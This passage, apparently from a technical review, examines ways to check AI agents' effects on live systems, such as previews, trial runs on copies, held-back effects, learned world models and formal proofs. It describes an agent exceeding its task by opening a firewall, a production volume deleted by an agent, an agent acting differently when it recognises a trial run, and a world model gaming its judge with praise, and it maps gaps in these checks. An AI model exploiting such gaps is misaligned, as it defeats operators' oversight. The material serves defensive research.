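Terraform also cannot always correctly read the objects it manages. Some fields can be written but not read, and an old version of a provider may not support new features of the service. If Terraform lacks permission to read an object, some services respond as if the object did not exist, and HashiCorp notes that Terraform then plans to create it again. Users can also set options that skip the reading step or restrict the plan to selected resources, so a reviewer needs to know which options the agent used.

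Yang and colleagues built NSync, which uses the cloud provider's log of API calls to find drift. Web consoles, command-line tools and Terraform all use this API, so the log also covers objects that Terraform does not manage. A language model works out from the log what someone meant to change and edits the configuration to match. In tests on 372 drift scenarios in five real Terraform projects, NSync solved 97% with three attempts, compared with 71% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. With one attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%.

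The log is more useful than the automatic repair for supervising an agent, because NSync treats outside changes as legitimate and missing from the configuration. If it added an unauthorised firewall rule to the configuration, every later plan would treat the open firewall as correct.

### Other previews

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, offers a dry run on the server. The request goes through the same permission checks, default values and validation as a real request, but the server does not store the result. The server may also call *admission webhooks*, which are outside programs that inspect or modify requests, and one of these might write to its own database even during a dry run. Kubernetes therefore requires each webhook to declare either that it has no side effects or that it suppresses them in dry runs, but does not verify the declaration. The dry run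 also omits whatever happens after storage. For a request to run ten copies of a program, it shows what the server would store, but not whether any machine has room for the copies.

AWS CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, has separate functions for previews and for drift. A *change set* lists the resources that an update would add, modify or remove, and shows whether a modification may require replacing the resource. An ordinary change set compares the new configuration with the previous one, not with the live system, and the update can still fail, for example because the account reaches a quota. Drift detection checks the live system, but only for supported resource types and settings that the configuration specifies explicitly, so it can miss a change to a setting that the user left at its default.

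In many databases, a user can make a change inside a transaction, look at the result and then roll the transaction back. This is closer to a trial run than to a preview, because the database executes the commands. The result includes any changes made by triggers, which are routines that run automatically when data change. Rolling back does not undo effects outside the database, such as an email that a trigger caused another program to send. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the counters that number new rows keep their new values after a rollback, and the database may never test rules that it normally checks only when a transaction becomes final. The method does not help with the storage task, because the disk size and the firewall are settings outside the database.

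Redpanda's documentation for *rpk ai agent diff*, a much smaller tool, is unusually clear about such gaps. The command compares the configuration files of AI agents, called manifests, with the live versions. A clean result "proves only that the fields a manifest names match live". The command does not detect live resources that have no manifest, or drift in fields that a manifest omits. Terraform has much the same gaps, since it does not look for unmanaged resources and lets the provider keep existing values for many fields that the user leaves out. In the storage task, an empty preview is good evidence about the disk, but little evidence about the firewall unless the firewall is also in the configuration.

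### Checks that execute nothing

Many commands have no dry run, but a checker can still examine them before they run. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such a checker on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. One fifth were valid commands from a public collection, and the rest contained a deliberate error: a program that did not exist, broken syntax or an invalid option. The checker tests the syntax with the shell's parser, confirms that the program exists, and compares the options with those in the tool's help text.

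The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors without false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, when the checker had failed to extract a real option from the help text. When the checker skipped one ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

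Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, far more than one would expect from a competent agent. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the checker would catch 48 of the 50 invalid ones. With its 7.0% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 67 valid ones, so most alarms would be false. Althoubi proposes blocking a command only if it fails the syntax or program check, and giving a warning when an option looks doubtful.

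Althoubi's second experiment tested edits to program code, but its results also bear on stale plans. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, set the correct final version of each file in advance, and wrote the edits in several formats, some of which identify the place to change by line number and others by quoting the existing text. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never changed the wrong place, provided the program refused ambiguous matches, and they failed if the text was no longer there.

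An edit that quotes the old text specifies what the file should contain beforehand, and the program checks this just before making the change. An edit by line number has no such check, so it goes ahead even if the file has changed. The same kind of check could make saved infrastructure plans safer. A resize that went ahead only if the disk was still 100 GB would fail if somebody else had already enlarged it, regardless of the state file's serial number.

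Looser matching lets more edits succeed, but it also applies some in the wrong place. When the program accepted text that was merely similar, it silently misapplied 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts. Althoubi then required a close match that was clearly better than the next best one. This left one silent error in 8,320 trials, but the share of altered single edits that succeeded fell from 98% to 51%.

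*StateMirror* warns coding agents about faulty tool calls by testing each call's assumptions against the live system. For example, a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC` works only if a package called `dvc` exists and defines `DVC`. *StateMirror* extracts both assumptions from the code and checks them by reading files, without running anything. If it cannot determine whether an assumption holds, it lets the call through.

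The benchmark for *StateMirror* contains 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. *StateMirror* found 72.2% of the faulty calls, and 94.0% of the calls it flagged were faulty. Its median check took 1.5 milliseconds. Three language models judged the same actions from a summary of the files. They found between 45% and 54% of the faulty calls, raised more false alarms, and typically took about 15 seconds or more. Reading the actual state evidently helped more here than general reasoning ability.

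Most of the faulty calls that *StateMirror* missed relied on assumptions it had failed to extract from the code or command. In runs that eventually succeeded, it found only 53% of the faulty calls, partly because more of the errors in those runs depended on what happened while the program ran. False alarms were rare in live use. Across 385 tasks and 3,829 actions, it issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls failed when they ran. In a later trial, blocking faulty calls cut the agents' time by 15.8% but didn't change the number of tasks they solved, which was 48 of 79.

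Both methods look for actions that cannot work as written, but an unauthorised action usually does work. Althoubi explicitly assumes an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to get around the check. A command to open a firewall rule would pass if it had correct syntax, valid options and an existing target. The call that deleted PocketOS's production volume would also pass, because the volume existed and the token was valid.

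## What is gained by acting on a copy or holding effects back?

Unlike a preview, a *trial run* executes the real action, but on a copy of the system. The state diff of the copy then becomes the expectation for the live run. This works for commands that have no preview, and it shows effects the tool's author didn't anticipate. However, the expectation may be wrong where the copy differs from the live system.

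The check then has these steps:

1. Copy the state.
2. Run the action on the copy and compute the diff, which becomes the list of expected effects, E.
3. Compare E with the sanctioned effects, S, and stop if E contains anything that S does not allow.
4. Run the action on the live system.
5. Compare the observed effects, O, with E.

In the storage example, the firewall rule would open on the copy too, so E would include that change and only step 3 could catch it. Step 5 catches inaccuracies in the copy and anything the agent does differently the second time. A language model may choose other commands on a second attempt without any bad intent, and an agent that recognises a trial run could do so deliberately. Recording the commands from the trial and replaying them is therefore safer than letting the agent do the task again.

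### Making the copy

Copying a whole system before every action would be slow, so most tools use *copy-on-write*. The copy and the original share all their data at first, and only the parts that change take up new space. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that works this way. When a program first modifies a file on a branch, BranchFS copies that file into a separate layer and makes the change there. A deletion leaves a marker in the layer. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the original held 100 files or 10,000. The layer records only what the action changed or deleted, so it also provides most of the state diff.

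Several databases offer branches too. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) reports that these databases' designs favour either fast branching or fast queries. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, but reads in Dolt became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system handled all the test workloads at scale, though some involved thousands of branches. These limits matter less for a trial run, which needs one branch per action and can delete it afterwards.

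A copy sometimes needs to include the state of the terminal session as well as files and tables. DAPLab's *StateFork Give Agents a Rewind Button* (2026), from a laboratory at Columbia University, points out that later commands often depend on this state, which includes the current directory and variables set by earlier commands. If the agent has switched a script to debug mode and the copy lacks that setting, the script may change different things in the copy. DAPLab tested several kinds of copy by letting an agent backtrack during terminal tasks. Copies of files and process memory without the terminal session did worse than copies of files alone, because they took longer to make and the missing session confused the agent.

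None of these copies includes the disk size or the firewall. For the storage task, the operator would have to restore a backup as a second RDS database with its own firewall rules, or use a program that imitates AWS.

### How a copy differs from the live system

The most dangerous problem with a trial run on a copy is that it can still reach real outside services. Suppose PocketOS had first run its agent in a sandbox with a copy of the agent's files. The copy would have included the access token, and if the sandbox allowed network traffic, the trial run would have deleted the real production volume. BranchFS would not have prevented this, since discarding a branch does not undo network requests. A trial run therefore has to block outside services or replace them with stand-ins.

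*MIRAGE* (2026), which uses a language model to imitate services during software tests, measures a stand-in's accuracy at two levels. The weaker test checks whether replies have the right status codes, fields and data types, and the stricter one also checks the values. An expected diff needs the stricter level, because a stand-in for RDS could return a correctly structured reply that gives a speed limit of 3,000 after the resize, when the live Oracle database would have 12,000. Stand-ins can also get timing wrong. The tests in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) use moto, which imitates AWS's interfaces but not their delays or request limits. If a stand-in finishes the resize at once, E will lack the temporary "storage-optimization" status.

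A real copy on RDS can also give misleading timing if it holds less data than the live database. Classmethod's *Amazon RDS Storage Can Now Be Modified Up to 4 Times* reports that a 20 GB test database spent about ten minutes in storage optimisation, but AWS warns that the process can take several hours. Half an hour after the resize, the copy would be back to normal, while the live database could still be in storage optimisation.

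A small copy will also not trigger automatic scaling, which starts when free storage has been below 10% for at least five minutes, according to AWS's *RDS autoscaling low free storage*. On a nearly full live database, RDS might already have enlarged the disk to 110 GB. The observed change would then be 110 → 200 instead of the 100 → 200 in E.

The copy's history can also differ from the live database's. Since August 2026, AWS has allowed up to four storage changes in 24 hours, each as soon as the previous optimisation ends, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS now supports up to four storage modifications in 24 hours* (2026). If colleagues have already used all four on the live database, it will refuse a resize that worked on a fresh copy, and the storage change will be on the missing list. A resize can also fail only on the copy, because AWS does not allow storage changes on some databases restored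 from older backups. On such a copy, the trial resize would fail, E would be empty, and the successful live resize would look unexpected.

When the agent's permissions differ between the test account and production, the result depends on which account gives it more. If the agent can change firewall rules in the test account but not in production, the rule will be in E but not in O. Nothing bad has happened, but the operator learns that the agent tried to change the rule. If the agent can change the rules only in production, the change won't appear in the trial and will be an unexpected effect of the live run.

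Other people and programs do not use the copy, so any changes they make to the live system in the meantime appear only in O. BranchFS avoids this by making the original read-only while branches exist, but a database that serves customers cannot stop accepting changes. Simultaneous changes can also interact. According to AWS's *Managing capacity automatically with Amazon RDS storage autoscaling*, a manual resize cancels an automatic one that starts at the same time. This would never happen on an idle copy.

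Randomness affects fields such as timestamps and identifiers. If the agent opens the firewall by creating a new rule, that rule will have different identifiers on the copy and the live system. The banking platform's tests mask such values before comparing two versions of the software, so they miss any defect confined to those values. In the storage task, masking every identifier would make resizing the wrong database look the same as resizing the right one. A better method is to match each existing object on the copy with its live counterpart and mask only the identifiers of new objects.

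### Planarian

Agents often change local files and remote services in the same task, and restoring only the files leaves the two inconsistent. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *statepoints*, which are restorable versions of the agent's local files, its running processes and the remote state it has changed. To create one, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the agent's processes, saves them together with the files, and records how far the agent has got in its sequence of remote calls. The statepoint is valid only if every part succeeds.

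Most remote services cannot save and restore their state, so Planarian prepares a *compensating action* for each remote change, which is a second operation that reverses the first. The prototype does this for databases. A proxy between the agent and the database turns each SQL statement into a transaction of three statements:

1. Save the rows that the agent's statement is about to change.
2. Run the agent's statement.
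3. Record the keys of the rows it affected.

To return to an earlier statepoint, Planarian applies the compensating actions in reverse order and restores the files and processes. It rejects requests that it cannot reverse, without running them. The saved rows and keys would also be a good record for checking the agent's database changes, although Guo and colleagues use them only for recovery.

After a rollback, the agent's context (the text the model works from) still describes files and rows that no longer exist. Planarian keeps this history because the agent can learn from failed attempts. It also adds a notice that a rollback has taken place, with a description of the restored state and of what happened after that point last time.

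Planarian can also *fork* a statepoint, which creates a second sandbox for trying something else. But the fork covers remote state only if the service supports branches, as Neon and Dolt do. Otherwise, Planarian bars the fork from using the remote service. One could still try the action on the real service and reverse it afterwards, but other users would see the change in the meantime. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data that the agent uses. A system that relies on reversal could not handle the storage task, because nobody can reverse the resize.

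The experiments measured whether going back helps agents and how much time the system takes. An agent playing Mario scored 15 times as high with Planarian as without it, and in two other games the score was 1.4 times as high. A version that took snapshots but never went back also beat the plain agent, so part of the gain came from something other than going back, possibly the effect of snapshots on the game's timing.

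| Tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, including remote state | 3% | not compared |

For these timings, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's tool calls once and replayed them on each system, because a model would not make exactly the same calls each time. Planarian took a snapshot after every call, mostly while the agent was waiting for the model's next reply. The experiments show that recording the state after every action, which any comparison needs, can add little time. None of them tested whether anyone could detect misbehaviour this way.

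### Holding effects back

The trial run has to predict what a second run will do. Running the action only once avoids this, with its effects kept provisional and made permanent only if they pass the check. The sandbox Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) can do this for files. It runs the real command and captures what the command writes. It can then merge the changes into the real files, discard them or keep them for inspection. Wang and Zheng call the inspection a dry run, but the command does execute. The files that become permanent are the same ones that passed the check, so timestamps and random values cause no mismatch.

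*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole tasks. It applies local changes to a *shadow state*, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds messages and requests to outside services in an *outbox*. It also records which results the agent derived from which others. Suppose an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the record connects the message to the key.

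At the end Cordon checks everything together against three conditions, which Chen and colleagues write as

C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)

where I_t is what the user currently wants, A_t is the authority the agent has, and P_t is the system's policy. The subscript t stands for the time of the commit. If the user approved network changes in the morning and withdrew that approval at noon, a firewall change waiting in the outbox at one o'clock must fail. Cordon commits only if the task meets all three conditions, the outside effects are still waiting, and it can still reverse the local changes. An approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

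The three conditions together describe the sanctioned effects at that moment. Cordon has no predictor, so it compares O with S rather than E. Somebody has to put the user's intent and the policy into a form that a program can check. A prediction could be a fourth condition, so that an allowed but unexpected effect would also wait for review.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows they had built. A plain agent carried out the risky effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped the effect in all 45 before it became permanent. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed 5 too late. Each of the nine types of defence faced five workflows, so the total of 14 does not show how well they would work in combination. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. This was visible in the captured file change but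 not in the request.

All 45 workflows contained a risk, so they cannot be used to measure a false alarm rate. On a subset of one ordinary benchmark, the agent solved 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it solved 100% with or without Cordon. Cordon therefore rarely blocked anything the agent needed, although needless requests for approval would not affect these scores. When users approved every request, the average risky workflow took 31 seconds instead of 26. When they rejected every request, it took 24 because the agent stopped earlier.

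Undoing local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Two common ways of restoring files with Git, a version control program, failed in all 15 because they left behind new files that Git was not tracking. With an added cleanup step, 12 of 15 succeeded. The other three failures involved file permissions that Git does not restore.

In the storage task, Cordon would hold back the *request* to AWS, which gives the check less information than holding back the effects would. The outbox would contain a resize to 200 GB and a separate firewall change, and the check could reject the second. But if the resize itself also opened the firewall, the check could not detect that from the waiting request. The service also cannot answer a request that is held back, so an agent that needs a new server's address for its next step cannot continue until somebody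 releases the request that creates the server.

### Blockchain post-conditions

The Stacks blockchain already makes changes conditional on a declared expectation. Its users call *smart contracts*, programs stored on the blockchain, and often cannot tell what a contract will do. According to Stacks' *Post Conditions*, a user can limit which assets a transaction may move and how much of each. The limits are part of what the user signs, so the contract cannot alter them. If the result would break a limit, the whole transaction aborts.

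In one example from Stacks, a user wants to donate 5 STX, the blockchain's currency, but the contract attempts to transfer 100 instead. The network compares the attempted transfer with the declared 5 STX and aborts the transaction. In *deny mode*, the transaction also aborts if it includes any undeclared transfer, which makes this mode a frame condition for assets. In Stacks's example of this, a user expects to pay 2 STX for a digital collectible, but the contract attempts other transfers as well. *Allow mode* checks the declared limits but lets other transfers through.

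The conditions cover less than a full state diff. Hiro's *Deep Dive Post Conditions* explains that they check what an account sends, not what anyone receives or the final state. A buyer can therefore limit the payment but cannot make it conditional on receiving the collectible. The developer of the website or app usually writes the conditions. A dishonest developer could declare 100 STX instead of 5, and the transaction would go through unless the user noticed the figure in the wallet before signing.

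A draft proposal for Ethereum, a larger blockchain, would allow broader checks. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) would let a read-only program inspect the changes at the end of a transaction, with values from before and after, and cancel them if they fail its test. The user would still pay for the computation if the changes were cancelled, since attackers could otherwise occupy the network for free. The record of changes would omit any value that a contract changed and then changed back, and some values that the system deletes in bulk.

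Blockchains suit this method because the network performs every transfer itself and controls when each one becomes final. A cloud provider would have to make the resize and the firewall change provisionally to offer the same guarantee. An email provider cannot do the same when it lets someone read a message, because the reading cannot be undone.

### Effects that nobody can take back

A message can wait in an outbox while someone checks its text and recipient. Once it is sent, a rollback can't make the recipient forget it. Testing the message on a copy of the system doesn't help much either, because the copy has no real recipient to react to it. If the task depends on a reply, someone has to release the message before the outcome is known.

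Secrets are harder still, because reading one changes no file or setting and the state diff stays empty. A check has to record what the agent read, as Cordon does, and follow where the information goes. Restoring the files does not remove the secret from the agent's context, and Planarian deliberately preserves that context. The open firewall combines both problems. Closing the firewall again does not retrieve customer data that an outsider copied while it was open.

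Comparing states afterwards is still useful in these cases because it limits further damage. The operator can replace a leaked password, warn the people affected and stop the agent before its next action. The sooner the check runs, the more it helps. If the firewall opens at 10:00 and a check after each action finds it at 10:01, the operator has one minute of connection records to examine, instead of perhaps eight hours if the check runs only at the end of the day. For effects that have already left the outbox, Cordon keeps the destination, the origin of the data, the approval and the delivery status, which the operator needs to decide whom to warn.

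## How well can language models predict what an action changes?

Many actions have no preview, and some systems are too large or too closely tied to outside services to copy. In these cases, a language model can predict an action's effects from text, without running anything. A model used this way is a *world model*, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or its relevant features. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models predicted well when a system was small and they had its rules, but poorly when hidden rules in a large business system caused most of the changes.

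### Inputs and outputs

The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has a typical set-up. The input begins with instructions, the available actions, a description of the initial state and sometimes a few examples. The earlier actions and the system's responses follow, and then the new action. In symbols:

ô(t+1) = f(c, o≤t, a≤t)

Here c is the opening text, o≤t the responses so far, a≤t the actions including the new one, and ô(t+1) the predicted response.

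A response can leave out most of an action's effects. When an agent asks RDS for a larger disk, the service may simply reply that it is modifying the database. How useful a prediction is for a later comparison therefore depends on what the model has to produce:

| Output | In the storage task | Use in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Full next state | every database and network setting, with storage at 200 GB | complete, but long and mostly copied from the old state |
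| Next response | "status: modifying" | shows few side effects |
| List of changed fields | storage: 100 → 200 GB | a program can compare it directly with the state diff |
| Sentence | "The database will have more room." | somebody has to interpret it |

*MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine learning experiments, adds structured fields to the predicted terminal output. One field gives the error type, because it can be hard to tell from the output alone whether a program crashed.

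### Scores that reward copying

A model graded on the full state after an action can score well without predicting any changes. *ScratchWorld* (Lin, 2026) illustrates this with a small game written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. The game's state has 496 fields. Pressing the right arrow once moves a basket, which catches an apple, and six fields change. A program that copies the old state therefore gets 98.8% of the fields right.

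The basket starts at position 208 and normally moves 40 steps, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. A model that predicts 248 correctly identifies a field that changes but gets its value wrong. Lin gives credit only if both the field and the value are right, so copying scores zero.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) found the same problem with small software services. Each test changed a service's code or stored data, and models had to predict the service's responses to 40 later calls. A program that ignored the change got 75.7% of the responses right, more than any of the four models tested, but it got none of the affected responses right.

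### World of Workflows

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested predictions on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT problems, equipment and user accounts. The agent did not see the test system's business rules, over 4,000 of them, which make small automatic changes, or its 55 workflows, which carry out longer processes.

In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to a user who has the required security clearance. The first assignment gives the user more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance. That starts another workflow, which removes any item that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. The agent receives only success messages.

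The benchmark has 234 tasks, and 67 of them ask a model to predict the entries that one to five actions will add to the audit log. Each entry gives a table, a column, an old value and a new value, and a prediction counts only if all four are right. The model gets descriptions of the tables and tools and some examples, but not the rules. With E for the predicted entries and O for the actual ones, the score for one action is:

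score = |E ∩ O| / |E ∪ O|

The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of distinct entries in the predicted and actual lists combined. Gupta and colleagues print a log in which one update to an incident (a report of an IT problem) produces 88 entries across four tables, including tables for service deadlines and performance statistics. If a model predicts 10 entries and gets 8 right, the lists contain 88 + 10 − 8 = 90 distinct entries, so the score is 8/90, or about 9%.

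Although 80% of those predictions were correct, a comparison would report 80 unexpected effects and two missing ones. If the agent had also made an unauthorised change, it would be one of 81 unexpected effects.

GPT-5.1 scored 18% on average, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22%. All three models are from late 2025. Scores were between 22% and 32% for single actions and between 13% and 15% for sequences of five. On average, models got the whole list right between 5% and 9% of the time, and they never did for single actions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the single-action result was zero because the model did not see the initial state at the first step, but that doesn't explain why partial scores were highest for single actions.

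GPT-5.1 and Claude listed far too few changes. All three models scored above 50% on changes to user accounts but did badly on the knowledge base and the product catalogue. Some errors were only differences in format, such as predicting "0" where the log had "False", so a comparison program would need to treat such values as equal.

Models were much better at recognising a problem when they were given the actual changes. In a separate test, they had to find which of the company's policies a series of actions had broken, and which action broke them. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 4% of cases when it was given only the tools' responses and in 42% when it was given the audit log, so the log is valuable even without an accurate prediction.

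### The missing rules

Later models scored higher, but access to the rules made a larger difference than the choice of model. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) reports 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 on World of Workflows. This score is not directly comparable with the original results, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% in that paper's version and 22% in the original.

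They also built CascadeBench, which uses invented tables so that models cannot rely on remembered ones. It leaves out timestamps, identifiers and other bookkeeping. The scores use the same formula:

| Model | Without the business rules | With the business rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.8% | 40.4% |
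| Qwen 3.5 27B, trained on recorded changes | 10.6% | 50.9% |

A fairly small open model did about as well as the leading commercial ones in both columns. Training it on recorded changes helped when it had the rules but hardly at all when it did not, as expected, since the test systems had different rules from those in the training data. Even with the rules, the models missed or invented many changes. When only the table and field had to be right, the commercial models scored about 60%, so part of the remaining difficulty was working out the values.

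ServiceNow stores its rules in readable form, so a predictor can look them up. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues built an agent that searches the live system for relevant rules before each prediction. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues instead have an agent write its own list of rules in advance. The agent changes a record, looks for other changes that follow, and writes each rule as a condition and an effect. For example, when someone rejects an approval, the approval's sequence number becomes 99. The agent can also read the official definitions while it builds the list.

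Mishra and colleagues tested how well three language models predict an action's side effects in a small ServiceNow system with nine tables and 25 rules. They left out the changes that the action itself requested. The models scored between 76% and 90% with the written list, and between 69% and 83% with a fresh search for every question.

These are the best results for business software here, but the system was tiny compared with World of Workflows, and its rules always gave the same result for the same action. Even at this accuracy, many predictions would not match what actually changed. On average, the models with the written list predicted about 90% of the actual changes. If an action had five side effects and a model had an independent 90% chance of predicting each one, it would predict all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

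The researchers also changed the test system's rules across successive versions, altering one, adding another and removing a third. All three models updated the altered rule and added the new one to their lists, but none dropped the removed rule. A predictor that used one of these outdated lists would keep expecting a change that no longer happens, and the comparison would show a missing effect each time. Gupta and colleagues suggest using such differences between predicted and actual changes to correct the predictor.

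### Retrieving documentation

Manuals may contain some of the rules that nobody can read directly. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first tested what language models could predict about websites and desktop programs without help. Given a screen and an action, the models picked the correct next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse at writing plans for whole tasks, with only 50% to 65% of the plans matching the correct procedure.

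With relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of the plans matched the correct procedures. Some of this gain is expected because those procedures also came from tutorials. Agents also completed more tasks, with relative improvements of up to 23.4% on one benchmark and 16.3% on another, which is better evidence that the tutorials help.

R-WoM searches for tutorials, uses a language model to rank them by relevance, and gives the top-ranked ones to the world model. The world model then simulates several steps ahead for each action the agent is considering and ranks the results. In the storage task, this kind of search could find AWS's page on disk types, which lists the new speed limit. It would not find a company's private rule that notifies the finance department whenever a disk grows.

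A predictor also needs a way to mark values it cannot determine. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the world model looks up the stored state, known rules and earlier events before it predicts a change. If it cannot determine a value, such as the contents of an existing file, it generates a plausible one and records the uncertainty. A comparison with the actual result could accept any value there, treating it like an unknown value in a Terraform plan.

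### Training on recorded interactions

Language models learn something about the consequences of actions from ordinary text, and training on recorded interactions can improve their predictions, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured the gain in five text environments. They trained small models on recorded actions and responses and compared them with larger models that had seen only three examples. A prediction counted only if it matched the real response exactly:

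| Environment | Best model with three examples | Qwen2.5 7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench, calls to software tools | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs in the three simulated worlds, but on StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 examples. StableToolBench's calls to software tools are closer than household tasks to what an agent does in a cloud account, so the near-perfect result for household tasks is a poor guide to accuracy in a cloud account.

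The trained models also drifted over long sequences in the shopping environment, because they could not reproduce its search results. When Li and colleagues gave a model the real search results to start from, plans that GPT-4o made in the simulation worked almost as well in the actual environment. Li and colleagues also used the predictions to screen purchases before checkout, which raised the success rates of all seven agents tested.

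*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains one model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how many environments respond to actions, including terminals, software projects, web searches and phone apps. It tests the model on 2,170 real actions, with another language model judging each predicted response on five criteria such as factual accuracy and consistency. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. Training raised its score by 4 points and a smaller version's by almost 9. The best score for software projects was 68.5, but for web searches it was only 37.8.

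The judge required an exact match for results that followed from the action, but accepted plausible values for things that were already there, such as the version number of an installed program. A score of 58.7 therefore does not mean that 59% of the predictions were right. Accepting plausible values is reasonable for the system's main purpose, training agents in simulated environments. In a comparison with the live system, however, a plausible but wrong version number would count as a mismatch.

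During training, the world model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team responded partly by having programs check some of the predictions. A program that compares predicted and recorded changes field by field would not reward such phrases.

A world model's usefulness for supervision depends on whose actions are in its training data. Li and colleagues found that a world model trained only on GPT-4o's science experiments was unreliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini. Plans GPT-4o mini made in the world model's simulation succeeded in the real environment only 49% as often as its ordinary attempts there. When the training data came from four agents, its plans succeeded 81% as often.

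*MLE-World* keeps failed runs in its training data for a similar reason. A predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs. Likewise, a predictor trained only on well-behaved agents may be least accurate when an agent misbehaves, so its training data should include cases such as an agent changing a firewall in the middle of a storage task.

### Predicting what a program will do

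When a system's code is available, a model can try to predict an action's effects by reading the code. Lin tested this with seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On small artificial programs, the best model scored 30% when it saw only the current state and the action. When the models could also read the program, they scored between 42% and 55%. These figures come from only 17 cases, too few to compare the models reliably. On 72 cases from real Scratch projects, with the code hidden, every model scored zero.

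Running the programs gave the right answer every time. Anyone who has the code and can run it safely on a copy can therefore predict its effects better with a trial run than with a language model.

Zhang's experiment shows how much predictions depend on up-to-date information. When the models saw the correct responses to earlier calls, they exactly predicted between 54% and 62% of the responses that a change had affected. When they saw their own earlier predictions instead, the share fell to between 25% and 33%, and the first error typically came at the second or third call. Most of these tests ran without extended reasoning. Turning it on for one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, raised its accuracy from 62% to 81% when it saw the correct earlier responses.

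A check that records the state after every action can give the predictor the true state each time, so it should work better than predicting a whole task in advance. But the models also predicted changes that did not happen. In 106 cases where the change had no effect on later responses, they got between 15% and 18% of the responses wrong.

Predicting how large an effect will be is harder than predicting its direction. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), which uses simulated worlds with many agents, most models did better than chance at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower a quantity. Their estimates of the effect's size were nearly always less accurate than assuming no effect. If this carries over to cloud systems, a model might correctly predict that a larger disk can be faster but give the wrong speed.

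### Explicit models and proofs

A language model's knowledge of a system is spread over billions of numbers, so nobody can check it by reading them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an alternative with three explicit parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and other people or programs can check the proof.

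Applied to an agent that changes settings, and leaving uncertainty aside, the proof would have to show that:

for every permitted state s and action a, effects(s, a) ⊆ S

The function "effects" comes from the world model, and S is the set of sanctioned effects. In the storage task, a proof might show that no action available to the agent can open the firewall. Such a proof is stronger than checking one prediction because it covers every action before the agent takes any.

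Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols and guarantees nothing about the physical world, that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. Measurement is less of a problem for cloud settings, because a program can read most of them exactly, but the model can still be wrong. If it omits the rule that RDS spreads an Oracle database over four volumes at 200 GiB, a valid proof could show that a resize changes only the disk size, and the live database would still move to new volumes. Comparing predictions with observed changes could reveal this mistake, so it is useful even when there is a proof.

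Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. A person can read and test each rule in the list that Mishra and colleagues built in 2026, which is one of the properties that Dalrymple and colleagues want. But such a list is hard to make complete. The notation that Mishra and colleagues used could not express five of the 25 rules, including rules that run when somebody creates a record.

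A program that applied the list literally scored between 59% and 63% on its predictions, while a language model reading the same list scored between 76% and 90%. However, it would be much easier to prove things about the program's behaviour.

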